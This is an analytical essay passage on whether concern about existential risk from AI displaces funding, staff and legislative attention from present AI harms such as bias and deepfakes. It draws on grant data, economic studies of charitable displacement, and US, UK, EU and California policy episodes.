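A grant for existential risk displaced funding for present harms if its donor, or another donor who follows that donor's lead, would otherwise have funded work on present harms. Totals for the two fields can't show what donors would otherwise have funded, so a researcher has to look at funders one at a time.

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015. It could double those grants and still displace less funding for other concerns than a much smaller foundation that dropped a privacy group to fund research on rogue AI.

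### Where the money comes from

A funder can expand its existential-risk programme with new money that the donor would otherwise have kept, money from a cause outside AI (such as climate change), or money from work on other AI risks. Only the third option reduces funding for those other risks. Sometimes their funding increases instead, because worry about extinction brings a funder into AI and the funder then starts to support work on deepfakes or surveillance too.

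If M is the money moved from B to A, and F is the money that followed A into B, then

d = (F − M) / (rise in A)

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a method of budgeting that could cause displacement. The organisation has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each of its funds do about the same amount of good, moving money towards any fund where it would do more. Under that rule, growing worry about AI should pull money out of the other funds unless the whole budget grows. Total giving did grow in 2025, by more than 50 per cent to over $1 billion, and nearly every fund has more to spend in 2026, although the letter says some "zero-sum budget decisions" remain. The other funds include global health and farm animal welfare, so this kind of displacement would mostly hurt causes outside AI. It is therefore more relevant to the *Noema* essay's claim about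 other global problems than to complaints about algorithmic bias.

Coefficient Giving may also offer a case in which funding for A led to funding for B. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's $10 million to $30 million call for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. But Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) includes among its examples helping emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of their labour markets. That disruption is mostly a forecast, so work on it would count towards neither A nor B.

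### Five invented funders

The following invented panel shows how funding for B can rise while one funder displaces some of it. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year. In this example, funding for A would not have grown without the new concern about extinction.

| Funder | Rise in A | B before | B after | B if A had not risen | Effect on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New donor from the AI industry | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
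| Climate foundation | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Technology-policy foundation | 10 | 20 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| AI safety foundation | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Civil rights foundation | 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 55 | 70 | 75 | −5 |

Funding for B rises by $15 million, mostly because the civil rights foundation was already planning to expand. The true coefficient is (3 − 8)/80, or about −0.06, but comparing only the totals would give 15/80, or about +0.19.

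Even the true figure averages very different funders. At the technology-policy foundation, the coefficient is −8/10, or −0.8, and groups that relied on that foundation may have had to close. They would have good reason to say that existential risk funding displaced theirs, even though the effect across the field was small.

Other donors may also react. Suppose that $5 million of the civil rights foundation's increase went to groups that the technology-policy foundation had dropped. Without A's rise, the civil rights foundation would have given B $45 million instead of $50 million, so the net effect of A's rise on B would be zero. That $5 million might have come from the civil rights foundation's work on prisons, in which case the switch reduced funding for a cause outside AI.

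The hard part is estimating what each funder would otherwise have given. The best evidence is what the funder wrote before it changed course, such as an approved budget, a plan to renew a grant, or a ranked list of proposals. Asking the funder afterwards is less reliable, because few foundations would like to admit that they dropped a grantee for a more fashionable cause.

A funder's stated plans can also be an unreliable counterfactual. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Some months later, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that it was on track to nearly triple its main AI safety portfolio. A researcher who had used the letter as the counterfactual would have attributed the whole difference to whatever happened in between.

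### Counting the grants

Funders' own grant lists are the most current source and usually include each grant's purpose. American tax filings arrive later but cover foundations that publish nothing else, since private foundations file a return that names their grant recipients. Most other charities file Form 990, which gives the total contributions they received but doesn't publicly name the donors. Grant databases combine these sources and have the same gaps.

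Tax filings also need a lot of cleaning. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, a study of donations after tornadoes, Deryugina and Marx (2020) had to remove duplicate entries, correct charities' locations and allow for fiscal years that don't match the calendar.

Some funding is very hard to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that makes grants on a donor's advice, and its grants appear under the charity's name rather than the donor's. Even funders that publish lists of their grants leave some out. The *AI safety funder bulletin* adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, but the bulletin's compiler doesn't know the total of the grants that aren't public. AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety research. If a company moved ten engineers from testing for bias to testing for loss of control, that would be displacement, but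 no grant database would record it.

Multi-year grants can be counted by award or by spending. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Counting by award puts at least $138 million into a single year, while spreading each grant evenly over its term gives about $58 million a year. Awards are better for identifying when a funder changed its mind, and spending is better for estimating how much work the money supports. Both concerns should be counted the same way, because counting one by award and the other by spending would make the first one's rise look too big.

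Researchers can also easily count the same dollar twice. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) also appears on Ford Foundation's website, so adding up foundations' press releases would produce $36 million. Regranting causes a similar problem. One organisation in the *AI safety funder bulletin* began by training people and started making its own grants in 2026. If a bigger funder pays for those grants, a researcher should count the money either when it reaches the organisation or when it leaves, but not both.

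Funders define their programmes differently, and even one organisation's definition can vary. Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter says its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A later account from the organisation gives $168 million and $351 million for the same years because it also includes security and training people for the field. If B had lost $20 million as a result of the increase, the coefficient would be −0.18 on the narrower definition and −0.11 on the broader one.

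Grants that serve both concerns can be large enough to change the result. The Epoch AI grant will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI and for tracking what models can do. If a fifth of it went to measuring jobs that AI has already eliminated, present harms would receive $13.6 million, more than the $8 million that Humanity AI awarded to its first group of grantees.

### What funders have given

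Grunewald, who also did the 2023 search analysis, listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms: Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and AI for the People.

| Donor | Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2019 | $0.21m | Not given |
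| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2020 | $0.20m | Not given |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2021 | $0.57m | 5 years |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | August 2023 | $1.33m | 3 years |
| Ford | AI for the People | 2021 | $0.30m | Not given |
| Ford | DAIR | 2021 | $1.00m | 3 years |
| Ford | DAIR | August 2023 | $1.10m | 2 years |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | 2023 | $0.50m | 2 years |
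| MacArthur | AI for the People | 2021 | $0.20m | 2 years |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | 2023 | $0.35m | 2 years |
| MacArthur | DAIR | 2021 | $1.00m | 2 years |

The three organisations received grants worth $3.07 million in 2021, nothing in 2022 and $3.28 million in 2023, counted by award. Spreading each grant over its term, and assuming that the 2021 grant without a term lasted a year, gives about $1.35 million, $1.05 million and $1.87 million. Funding still fell in 2022 and rose in 2023, but both changes were much smaller than when counted by award.

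Grunewald concluded that groups working on present harms did not seem to be finding it harder to raise money. That is a fair conclusion for these three groups, and the two Ford grants in August 2023 are decent evidence against an immediate cut-off. The MacArthur grants are weaker evidence because Grunewald could not tell whether they came before or after that spring's warnings. Grunewald acknowledged that foundations may take longer than a few months to respond to a change in public mood.

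These organisations are also among the best known in their field. Buolamwini was prominent in the argument about extinction, and a donor who disliked talk of extinction may have wanted to support its critics. A less famous group that tests benefits systems for errors could have lost a grant in the same month without appearing in the table. A better sample would include every organisation that had a grant in 2022 for work on present harms, even those that later closed.

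Later pledges are much bigger. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how long. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced another coalition of ten foundations, with a budget averaging $100 million a year over five years. The two pledges can be added together only if the second is entirely new money.

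Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in May 2026, with $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call. TechEquity and the Pulitzer Center each received $500,000. TechEquity tries to hold technology companies accountable for their economic effects, and the Pulitzer Center trains and supports journalists who report on AI. Humanity AI also funds work on the arts, education and security, so a researcher shouldn't count all of its $500 million as money for present harms.

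Coefficient Giving's AI safety portfolio is growing faster. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The gap between the two sides is weak evidence about displacement, and so is the growth in both. Without the rise in concern about extinction, the ten foundations might have promised $600 million or $300 million. The lower figure is plausible because a foundation that thought extinction was getting too much attention might have given more to present harms in response. That would count as complementarity, even though the donor opposed the focus on extinction. ChatGPT would probably have raised funding for both concerns anyway.

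The sizes of these budgets limit how negative the coefficient could be. Coefficient Giving's commitments are set to rise by about $650 million in 2026. If that rise eliminated other funding equal to Humanity AI's average annual budget of $100 million, the coefficient would be −100/650, or about −0.15, even though the loss would be disastrous for organisations that depend on such grants.

### Tornadoes and disaster appeals

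Nobody appears to have estimated displacement between AI funders. Economists have estimated it for other kinds of giving by studying sudden events that made one cause more urgent.

Deryugina and Marx studied 327 fatal American tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. They measured donations by the tax deductions people claimed for gifts to any registered charity, and compared the same postal areas in years with and without tornado deaths elsewhere in the state. Each death raised giving by $2.21 million among people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado. The standard error was $1.09 million, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about $0.07 million to $4.35 million.

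Because this figure covers gifts to all charities, it already subtracts anything donors took from other causes. If they had only moved their money, total giving would not have risen. So the study narrowly rules out full displacement, but not partial displacement. For example, if these donors gave tornado victims $3 million per death and total giving rose by $2.21 million per death, other causes lost $0.79 million, a coefficient of about −0.26.

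Deryugina and Marx found no significant fall in donations to charities in the donors' own areas. An earlier version of the study ruled out losses there of more than 16 per cent of the money that went to victims, so the coefficient would be no lower than −0.16. The final version doesn't repeat that limit, and it can't test for losses at charities in other states.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses better data on where the money went. It tracks more than 100,000 British donors day by day from 2009 to 2014, through six national appeals for overseas disasters. In the 20 weeks after an appeal began, donations to the charities that ran it were about 70 per cent higher than usual. Donations to all other charities rose by 10 per cent in the first five weeks, then fell below normal, leaving them about 0.8 per cent lower over the full 20 weeks.

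Full displacement would have cut donations to the other charities by about 4.5 per cent, and the data are inconsistent with a fall that large. The estimated fall was 0.8 per cent, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.18 and is not statistically different from zero. Total giving rose by an estimated 7 per cent or slightly less, which suggests there was no displacement. The two estimates are not exactly consistent with each other because both are averages of logarithms. Together they make a coefficient of −1 (full displacement) very unlikely and are compatible with 0 (no displacement).

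Donations to health charities were 5 per cent lower over the 20 weeks, so a small average effect can again hide a loss for one type of charity. Two annual charity telethons, however, raised donations to other charities for several weeks, with no sign of a later fall.

The change of sign after the first few weeks is a reason for caution about the grants of August 2023. Ford gave new money to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR before its 2021 grants to them had run out. The new grants may have been additional, or Ford may have brought forward money it would have given in 2024 anyway. Anyone with Ford's grant list up to 2026 could check whether a gap followed. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith similarly suggested that charities may need to keep up their fundraising after an early rise in donations.

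These studies offer some support for the view that AI's two concerns can grow together, but they cover household donors rather than foundations. A family can give more by spending less on itself. Many foundations aim to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, the legal minimum for private foundations in America, so a new programme is more likely to take money from an old one. Extinction and biased algorithms are also more alike than tornado relief and a local museum, and donors may treat similar causes as substitutes. Deryugina and Marx cite a Facebook fundraising experiment by Adena and Hager that found marginally significant displacement between related causes.

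### HIV and other health aid

Aid for HIV is a closer parallel, because large institutions provide it and it is in the same field as the causes it may displace. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman, with Berlan and Hafner, calculated that HIV's share of international health aid rose from 5.5 per cent in 1998 to almost half in 2007. Shiffman had noted in 2008 that total aid for health and population roughly quadrupled between 1992 and 2005, which may have reduced the effect on other diseases. If a total quadruples while one cause's share grows from 5 per cent to half, the amount for everything else still about doubles. Shiffman thought that HIV might have held back funding for health systems and population programmes while helping some other priorities.

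Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to estimate the effect using the amounts that donors actually paid to each recipient country between 1991 and 2007. They related aid for other health concerns to aid for HIV in the same year and the year before, controlling for national income, lasting differences between countries, and anything that affected all countries in a given year.

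When a country's HIV aid rose by 1 per cent, its aid for the general health sector fell by 0.09 per cent. Malaria aid fell a year later, probably by about 0.11 per cent. (A working-paper version gives 11 per cent, but this is almost certainly a slip because the model uses logarithms.) Lordan and colleagues found no displacement of tuberculosis aid, which they attribute to the close link between the two diseases, since people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis. This supports the idea that related causes can avoid displacement, but it does not show that HIV money helped tuberculosis funding.

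These percentages are not displacement coefficients. Suppose a country receives $10 million for HIV and $20 million for its health sector. A 1 per cent rise in HIV aid is $100,000, and a 0.09 per cent fall in health-sector aid is $18,000, so the coefficient is −0.18. If the country instead receives $50 million for HIV and $5 million for its health sector, the coefficient is only about −0.01.

Lordan and colleagues no longer found displacement when they looked only at countries where at most 1 per cent of adults had HIV. That might mean that small HIV programmes don't displace anything, or that there were too few observations to detect displacement.

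They also found no sign that HIV aid to one country reduced other health aid elsewhere, but this result is weak. Their model removes changes that affected every country in the same year, so it would have missed most of the effect if donors had paid for HIV programmes by holding back malaria aid worldwide. Shiffman's global totals would include such a change but can't separate it from other trends. The two approaches look for different kinds of displacement, and neither follows individual donors. An AI study that used only the grants each organisation received wouldn't follow them either.

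The HIV and disaster studies disagree less than they seem to, since all of them are compatible with partial displacement and none suggests that rival causes lost a dollar for every dollar that HIV or disaster relief gained. Differences between donors probably explain some of the remaining disagreement, because an aid agency has less freedom than a household to increase its total giving. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, studied health services in sub-Saharan Africa rather than aid itself, and found that HIV money strengthened some services and crowded out others.

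### Staff and students

AI grants can also affect B by paying for jobs that go to people who would otherwise have worked on it. Coefficient Giving says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages some of its grantees to offer higher salaries, partly because AI companies can pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year.

Suppose an organisation that audits algorithms has $1 million for salaries and employs ten people at $100,000 each. If competition from AI safety groups pushes the going rate to $125,000, it can afford only eight, even though its funding hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore collect data on job advertisements, salaries and vacancies as well as grants.

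Training programmes may affect people's careers for much longer than a single grant does. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. These figures don't measure how many alumni would otherwise have worked on present harms.

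MATS could test for displacement by tracking applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected. If, five years later, 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second worked on existential risk, while 4 per cent and 10 per cent worked on present harms, the coefficient would be (4 − 10)/(80 − 50), or −0.2. A study would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that six-point difference. It would also miss students who decided against working on algorithmic bias before they applied, perhaps because a university group had already persuaded them that extinction was more important.

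## Testing for displacement in the time of legislators and regulators

Legislators' and regulators' time is probably harder to expand than attention, news space or money. A new donor can increase funding for AI, but the US Senate can debate only one bill on its floor at a time. In September 2026 the House of Representatives had one week to act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

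The limits on legislators' and regulators' time are fairly easy to observe. Legislatures publish their calendars, committees have a known number of meeting slots, and agencies know how many of their staff understand machine learning. If a regulator has six such specialists and assigns four to test models for loss of control, only two can examine benefits systems until it hires more.

Some bills need hardly any floor time, though. The Senate passes many by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works if no senator objects. It passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against AI-enabled sexual exploitation, without opposition in January 2026, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Competition for floor time is fiercer among contested bills, which can take days.

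### Institutions that take up few issues at once

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the best-known account of how governments divide their attention, starting with *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* in 1993. They argue that a legislature handles many issues at once by giving them to specialised committees, where policy usually changes little from year to year, but that its leaders can deal with only a few at a time. When an issue reaches the leaders, policy may change abruptly and then settle again, a pattern that Baumgartner and Jones call punctuated equilibrium.

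If they are right, extinction risk could push present harms off the leaders' agenda while barely changing the committees' agendas. A homeland security subcommittee's hearing on rogue AI doesn't take a hearing slot from the committee that deals with labour. Researchers should therefore estimate the displacement coefficient separately for committees and for the floor.

A reform under discussion could change this. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own jurisdictions. A new committee would add hearing time for AI. But if the existing committees gave up their AI work, both concerns would compete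 for the new committee's time, which would make displacement more likely.

Baumgartner and Jones also founded the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts congressional hearings, laws and other records since the 1940s into about 20 major topics and more than 200 subtopics. It has no separate codes for the two AI concerns, so researchers can't use it to measure displacement between them directly. It is more useful for studying whether AI displaces other topics. A researcher could use it to see whether a committee's AI hearings added to its usual workload or replaced hearings on another subject, such as broadband.

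### What to count

| Measure | What it captures | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearings | Committee time | One hearing can cover both concerns, and many lead to nothing |
| Bills introduced | Members' interest | Introducing a bill costs almost nothing |
| Bills that reach a vote or become law | Progress through scarce stages | Small numbers, and a short bill may pass inside a huge one |
| Clauses | What a law covers | A long clause can be weak and a short one strong |
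| Staff posts | Capacity to do the work | Job titles are vague, and one person may do both kinds of work |
| Consultations | What officials plan to do | Officials may ask for views and then do nothing |
| Enforcement actions | Use of existing powers | They lag by years and depend on how many firms break the law |

The number of bills introduced is the easiest thing to count and probably the worst measure. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference, among other subjects. These bills show that some members still cared about present harms, but they are weak evidence of how Congress used its floor time, because it passed none of them that year.

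Researchers can also compare how fully government documents cover each risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* covers 684 federal documents, both enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. Of these, 87 mention unfair discrimination and 37 cover it in detail. Only 38 mention AI pursuing its own goals, and 10 cover that in detail. AI with dangerous capabilities is mentioned in 123 and covered in detail in 40. So these documents did not neglect discrimination in favour of rogue AI. But the figures pool six years, so they can't show whether discrimination would have received more space without the rise in concern about extinction. They also leave out general civil rights law, which applies to biased software too.

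The same study found that some measures took as long as 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. At that pace, a bill introduced on the day Jacob Coxon resigned would become law in July 2028, so a count of new laws in 2027 would not include it.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Judging by their titles, two of the hearings were about present harms, one on journalism and the other on election deepfakes. Leach argues that witnesses and senators sidelined current harms by dwelling on AI's potential benefits, such as curing cancer. If so, a researcher who timed only the discussion of extinction and present harms would miss a third subject that competed with both for time. Leach identified themes but did not time them, so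 the size of this effect is unknown. The recordings are public, so coders could time all three subjects.

### The American executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both concerns. It has separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and one on safety and security. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month about a shift in legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Comparing the lengths of the sections would be a poor test of displacement, because the one on safety and security also deals with deepfakes.

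A critic can still point out that the order acted more forcefully on catastrophic risk than on discrimination. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make companies report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, while on discrimination it mostly told federal agencies to write guidance. Fear of catastrophe may explain the difference, but so may the limits of Biden's legal powers. The 1950 law concerns national defence, and he had no comparable power to make private employers test their hiring software. Critics would have to rule out this second explanation before calling the difference displacement.

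Drafts of Biden's executive order on AI could settle whether concern about extinction displaced attention to present harms. If officials removed firm duties on discrimination to make room for rules on powerful models, it did. If the White House had planned something closer to its non-binding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and alarm about extinction led it to issue a stronger order, that alarm helped efforts to address present harms. Researchers can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office.

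President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A count of federal rules in force would fall for both concerns that month, with the change of government as the common cause.

### The Bletchley summit

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 looks like clearer evidence of displacement. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, which all relate to existential risk. The fourth covered effects on society, including those on democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

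The coefficient depends on what the British government would otherwise have done. If it would have held a summit with four roundtables on present harms, then present harms lost three roundtables and existential risk gained three, so the coefficient is −1. If it would have held no summit, then present harms gained one roundtable and existential risk gained three, so the coefficient is about +0.33. The second possibility is quite plausible, since alarm about powerful models was the main reason for the summit.

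The organisers explained that wider harms such as bias were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by countries' own processes. One such international process was the Council of Europe's negotiation of a treaty on AI and human rights, which was under way at the time. If the British government moved officials from those talks to the summit, work on present harms lost staff, even if those harms would never have had a summit. The department's staffing records for 2023 would show whether it did. The chairs' published summaries would also help, because a roundtable on misuse counts as a discussion of existential risk only if people there discussed permanent catastrophe.

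### Britain's institute changes its name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's original plans had included research on AI's effects on society. This is an explicit case of an official body dropping work on a present harm while continuing its work on severe risks.

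The government also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so the change was not a simple trade. Suppose six people had worked on bias, and four moved to criminal misuse and two to loss of control. Work on bias would have lost six posts, but work on present harms as a whole would have lost only two. A critic who cares about bias could fairly object to losing all six, but four of them would have gone to work on crime rather than extinction.

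The institute might have dropped its work on bias for political reasons, even if nobody had worried about extinction. The Trump administration had just taken office and was hostile to such work, and the British government wanted good relations with it. Comparing the institute's staff lists by team from before and after February 2025 would show where the posts went, and ministers' correspondence might show why. A researcher could also check whether another British regulator took over the work.

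### California in 2024

California's legislature considered bills on both concerns in 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and AB 2930 would have regulated automated decisions that discriminate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. AB 2930 never reached him because its author shelved it in late August, after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes.

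Business opposition is enough to explain why AB 2930 failed, although the fight over SB 1047 may have made matters worse. The argument for displacement is that SB 1047 used up the legislature's time and willingness to confront the technology industry, leaving too little for AB 2930. But a similar discrimination bill had already failed in May 2023, before SB 1047 existed. In May 2024, a comparable bill died in Connecticut after the governor threatened a veto, and Colorado passed one. Neither state was debating anything like SB 1047.

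The best evidence would be the reasons for the August amendments. The Senate Appropriations Committee decides many bills in a single rapid session with little public explanation, so researchers would probably have to interview the members and staff involved. Lobbying reports list the bills that each company tried to influence, which would show whether the same lobbyists were opposing both bills.

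The deepfake laws also show why researchers need to check official texts and court rulings before counting a law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the election deepfake laws that Newsom had signed. A researcher who relied on a list of bills signed in 2024 would still count them as progress on present harms.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It did not postpone the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and include managing the risk of losing control of the models. The timetable therefore looks like displacement, because it delays the rules that matter most for biased decisions.

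Yet the same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply in December 2026. Legislators evidently had time to address that present harm after xAI's Grok chatbot produced such images on a large scale. The usual explanations for the postponement, late technical standards and business complaints about costs, have little to do with extinction.

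This case also shows a weakness in counting hours. Members of the European Parliament spent many hours on high-risk systems to delay the rules for them. Those hours count towards present harms, even though people at risk of biased decisions would rather Parliament had not spent them. Researchers should record whether each measure strengthens or weakens protection.

Staff records from the European Commission's AI Office would help decide between the explanations. If specialists left work on high-risk guidance to write rules for powerful models, and the guidance was late as a result, that would be good evidence of displacement. If the standards were late because companies and experts couldn't agree on them, it would be hard to blame concern about extinction.

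### American legislators after September 2026

The September warnings drew congressional leaders' attention to existential risk, but Congress passed no AI safety law before the midterms. The warnings mostly revived existing bills, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. One was the Frontier Act, introduced in July after the Hugging Face break-in.

In the Senate, objections stopped two attempts to use the shortcut. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" for advanced AI. Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). At the end of the month, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat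 Mark Warner. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026), so a lack of time did not stop the AI bill.

Talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a further bill also stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz blaming the lack of agreement between the parties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites President Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle.

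These obstacles would have affected bills on present harms too. The House was away for six weeks, so it could not have passed any in that time. The DEFIANCE Act was already pending there in January, and the warnings can't have caused a delay that began eight months before them.

Hearings offer some evidence that attention to one concern can help the other. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", which focused partly on the Hugging Face break-in. The chair, Josh Hawley, argued there that AI companies should pay for harm their products cause (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He wanted to discuss liability "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His examples, such as an AI agent crashing a hospital's emergency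 room, were hypothetical, so much of the hearing might count towards neither concern. But a liability law could help people whom an AI agent has actually harmed, and the hearing might not have happened without the alarm about rogue AI.

The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, external auditors and board committees to oversee them. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised hacking, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The passages quoted there don't mention bias or jobs. This omission is evidence of displacement only if the White House would otherwise have sought promises on those subjects, which is doubtful given Trump's dislike of regulation. The companies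 have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The auditors' contracts will give a better idea of which harms the accord covers in practice.

Regulators did not drop consumer protection. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and also asked for their marketing materials and privacy policies. The investigation began before the warnings, but staff hours by subject would show whether the warnings changed its emphasis.

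California's record for the same month is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because the state's legislature finished its session on 31 August, a week before Coxon resigned. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on 10 September, seven on data centres on 21 September and 13 more AI bills on 30 September, including one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Legislators had already spent their time on these bills, so the warnings could have affected only Newsom's decision to sign or veto them.

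The months after the election are more informative about Congress. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and permitting that includes protections against higher electricity bills from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the Senate took up at least one present harm soon after the warnings. Most of the bill concerns other things, so only part of the debate should count as time spent on that harm.

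A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia then took up time that might have gone to either concern. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced two congressional hearings in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The scandal might explain a fall in hearings on biased decisions that month.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the time officials have spent on both concerns since September, and a simple count of hearings would have little statistical power. Suppose Senate committees would normally hold eight hearings on present harms from AI in two months. If the hearings are independent, the standard deviation is about √8, or 2.8, and the smallest fall the count could reliably detect is 2.8 times that, or about eight hearings, which is nearly all of them.

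State legislatures would be a better test, because there are 50 of them and many start their sessions in January. Researchers could compare how far bills on present harms progress in states that take up new bills on catastrophic risk and in states that don't. They should record each bill's stage from the legislature's website, because news reports often call a bill "blocked" when one member has objected to a shortcut and the bill can still pass.

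### Laws that serve both concerns

Some legal tools can reduce both kinds of risk. An audit can test whether a model discriminates or will help make a weapon. Incident reporting rules, which require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong, can cover a wrongful arrest as well as an escaped AI agent. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who reports either kind of problem. In September 2026 California created a certification system for independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors, which could support both kinds of audit.

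Time spent on these tools is hard to assign. Suppose a committee would have spent 12 hours on present harms and none on existential risk. After a rise in concern about extinction, it spends four hours on extinction alone, nine on present harms alone and five on rules for auditors. The coefficient depends on who gets credit for those five hours:

| Treatment of the five shared hours | Existential risk | Present harms | Displacement coefficient |
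| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count for neither | 4 | 9 | −0.75 |
| Count for existential risk only | 9 | 9 | −0.33 |
| Split equally | 6.5 | 11.5 | −0.08 |
| Count for both | 9 | 14 | +0.22 |

Counting the hours for both concerns is reasonable only if the finished law would help with both. Many laws that appear to serve both cover only the largest developers or models. The Frontier Act, for example, would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have required twice-yearly audits of only the largest frontier developers (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither bill would require an audit of a small company that sells biased hiring software. Even if that software ran on a large company's model, an auditor might examine the model without seeing the hiring decisions.

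Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that its focus on the biggest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous. High thresholds make sense for preventing extinction, because the most capable models are the most likely to cause it, but much less sense for preventing discrimination, which a simple scoring formula can cause.

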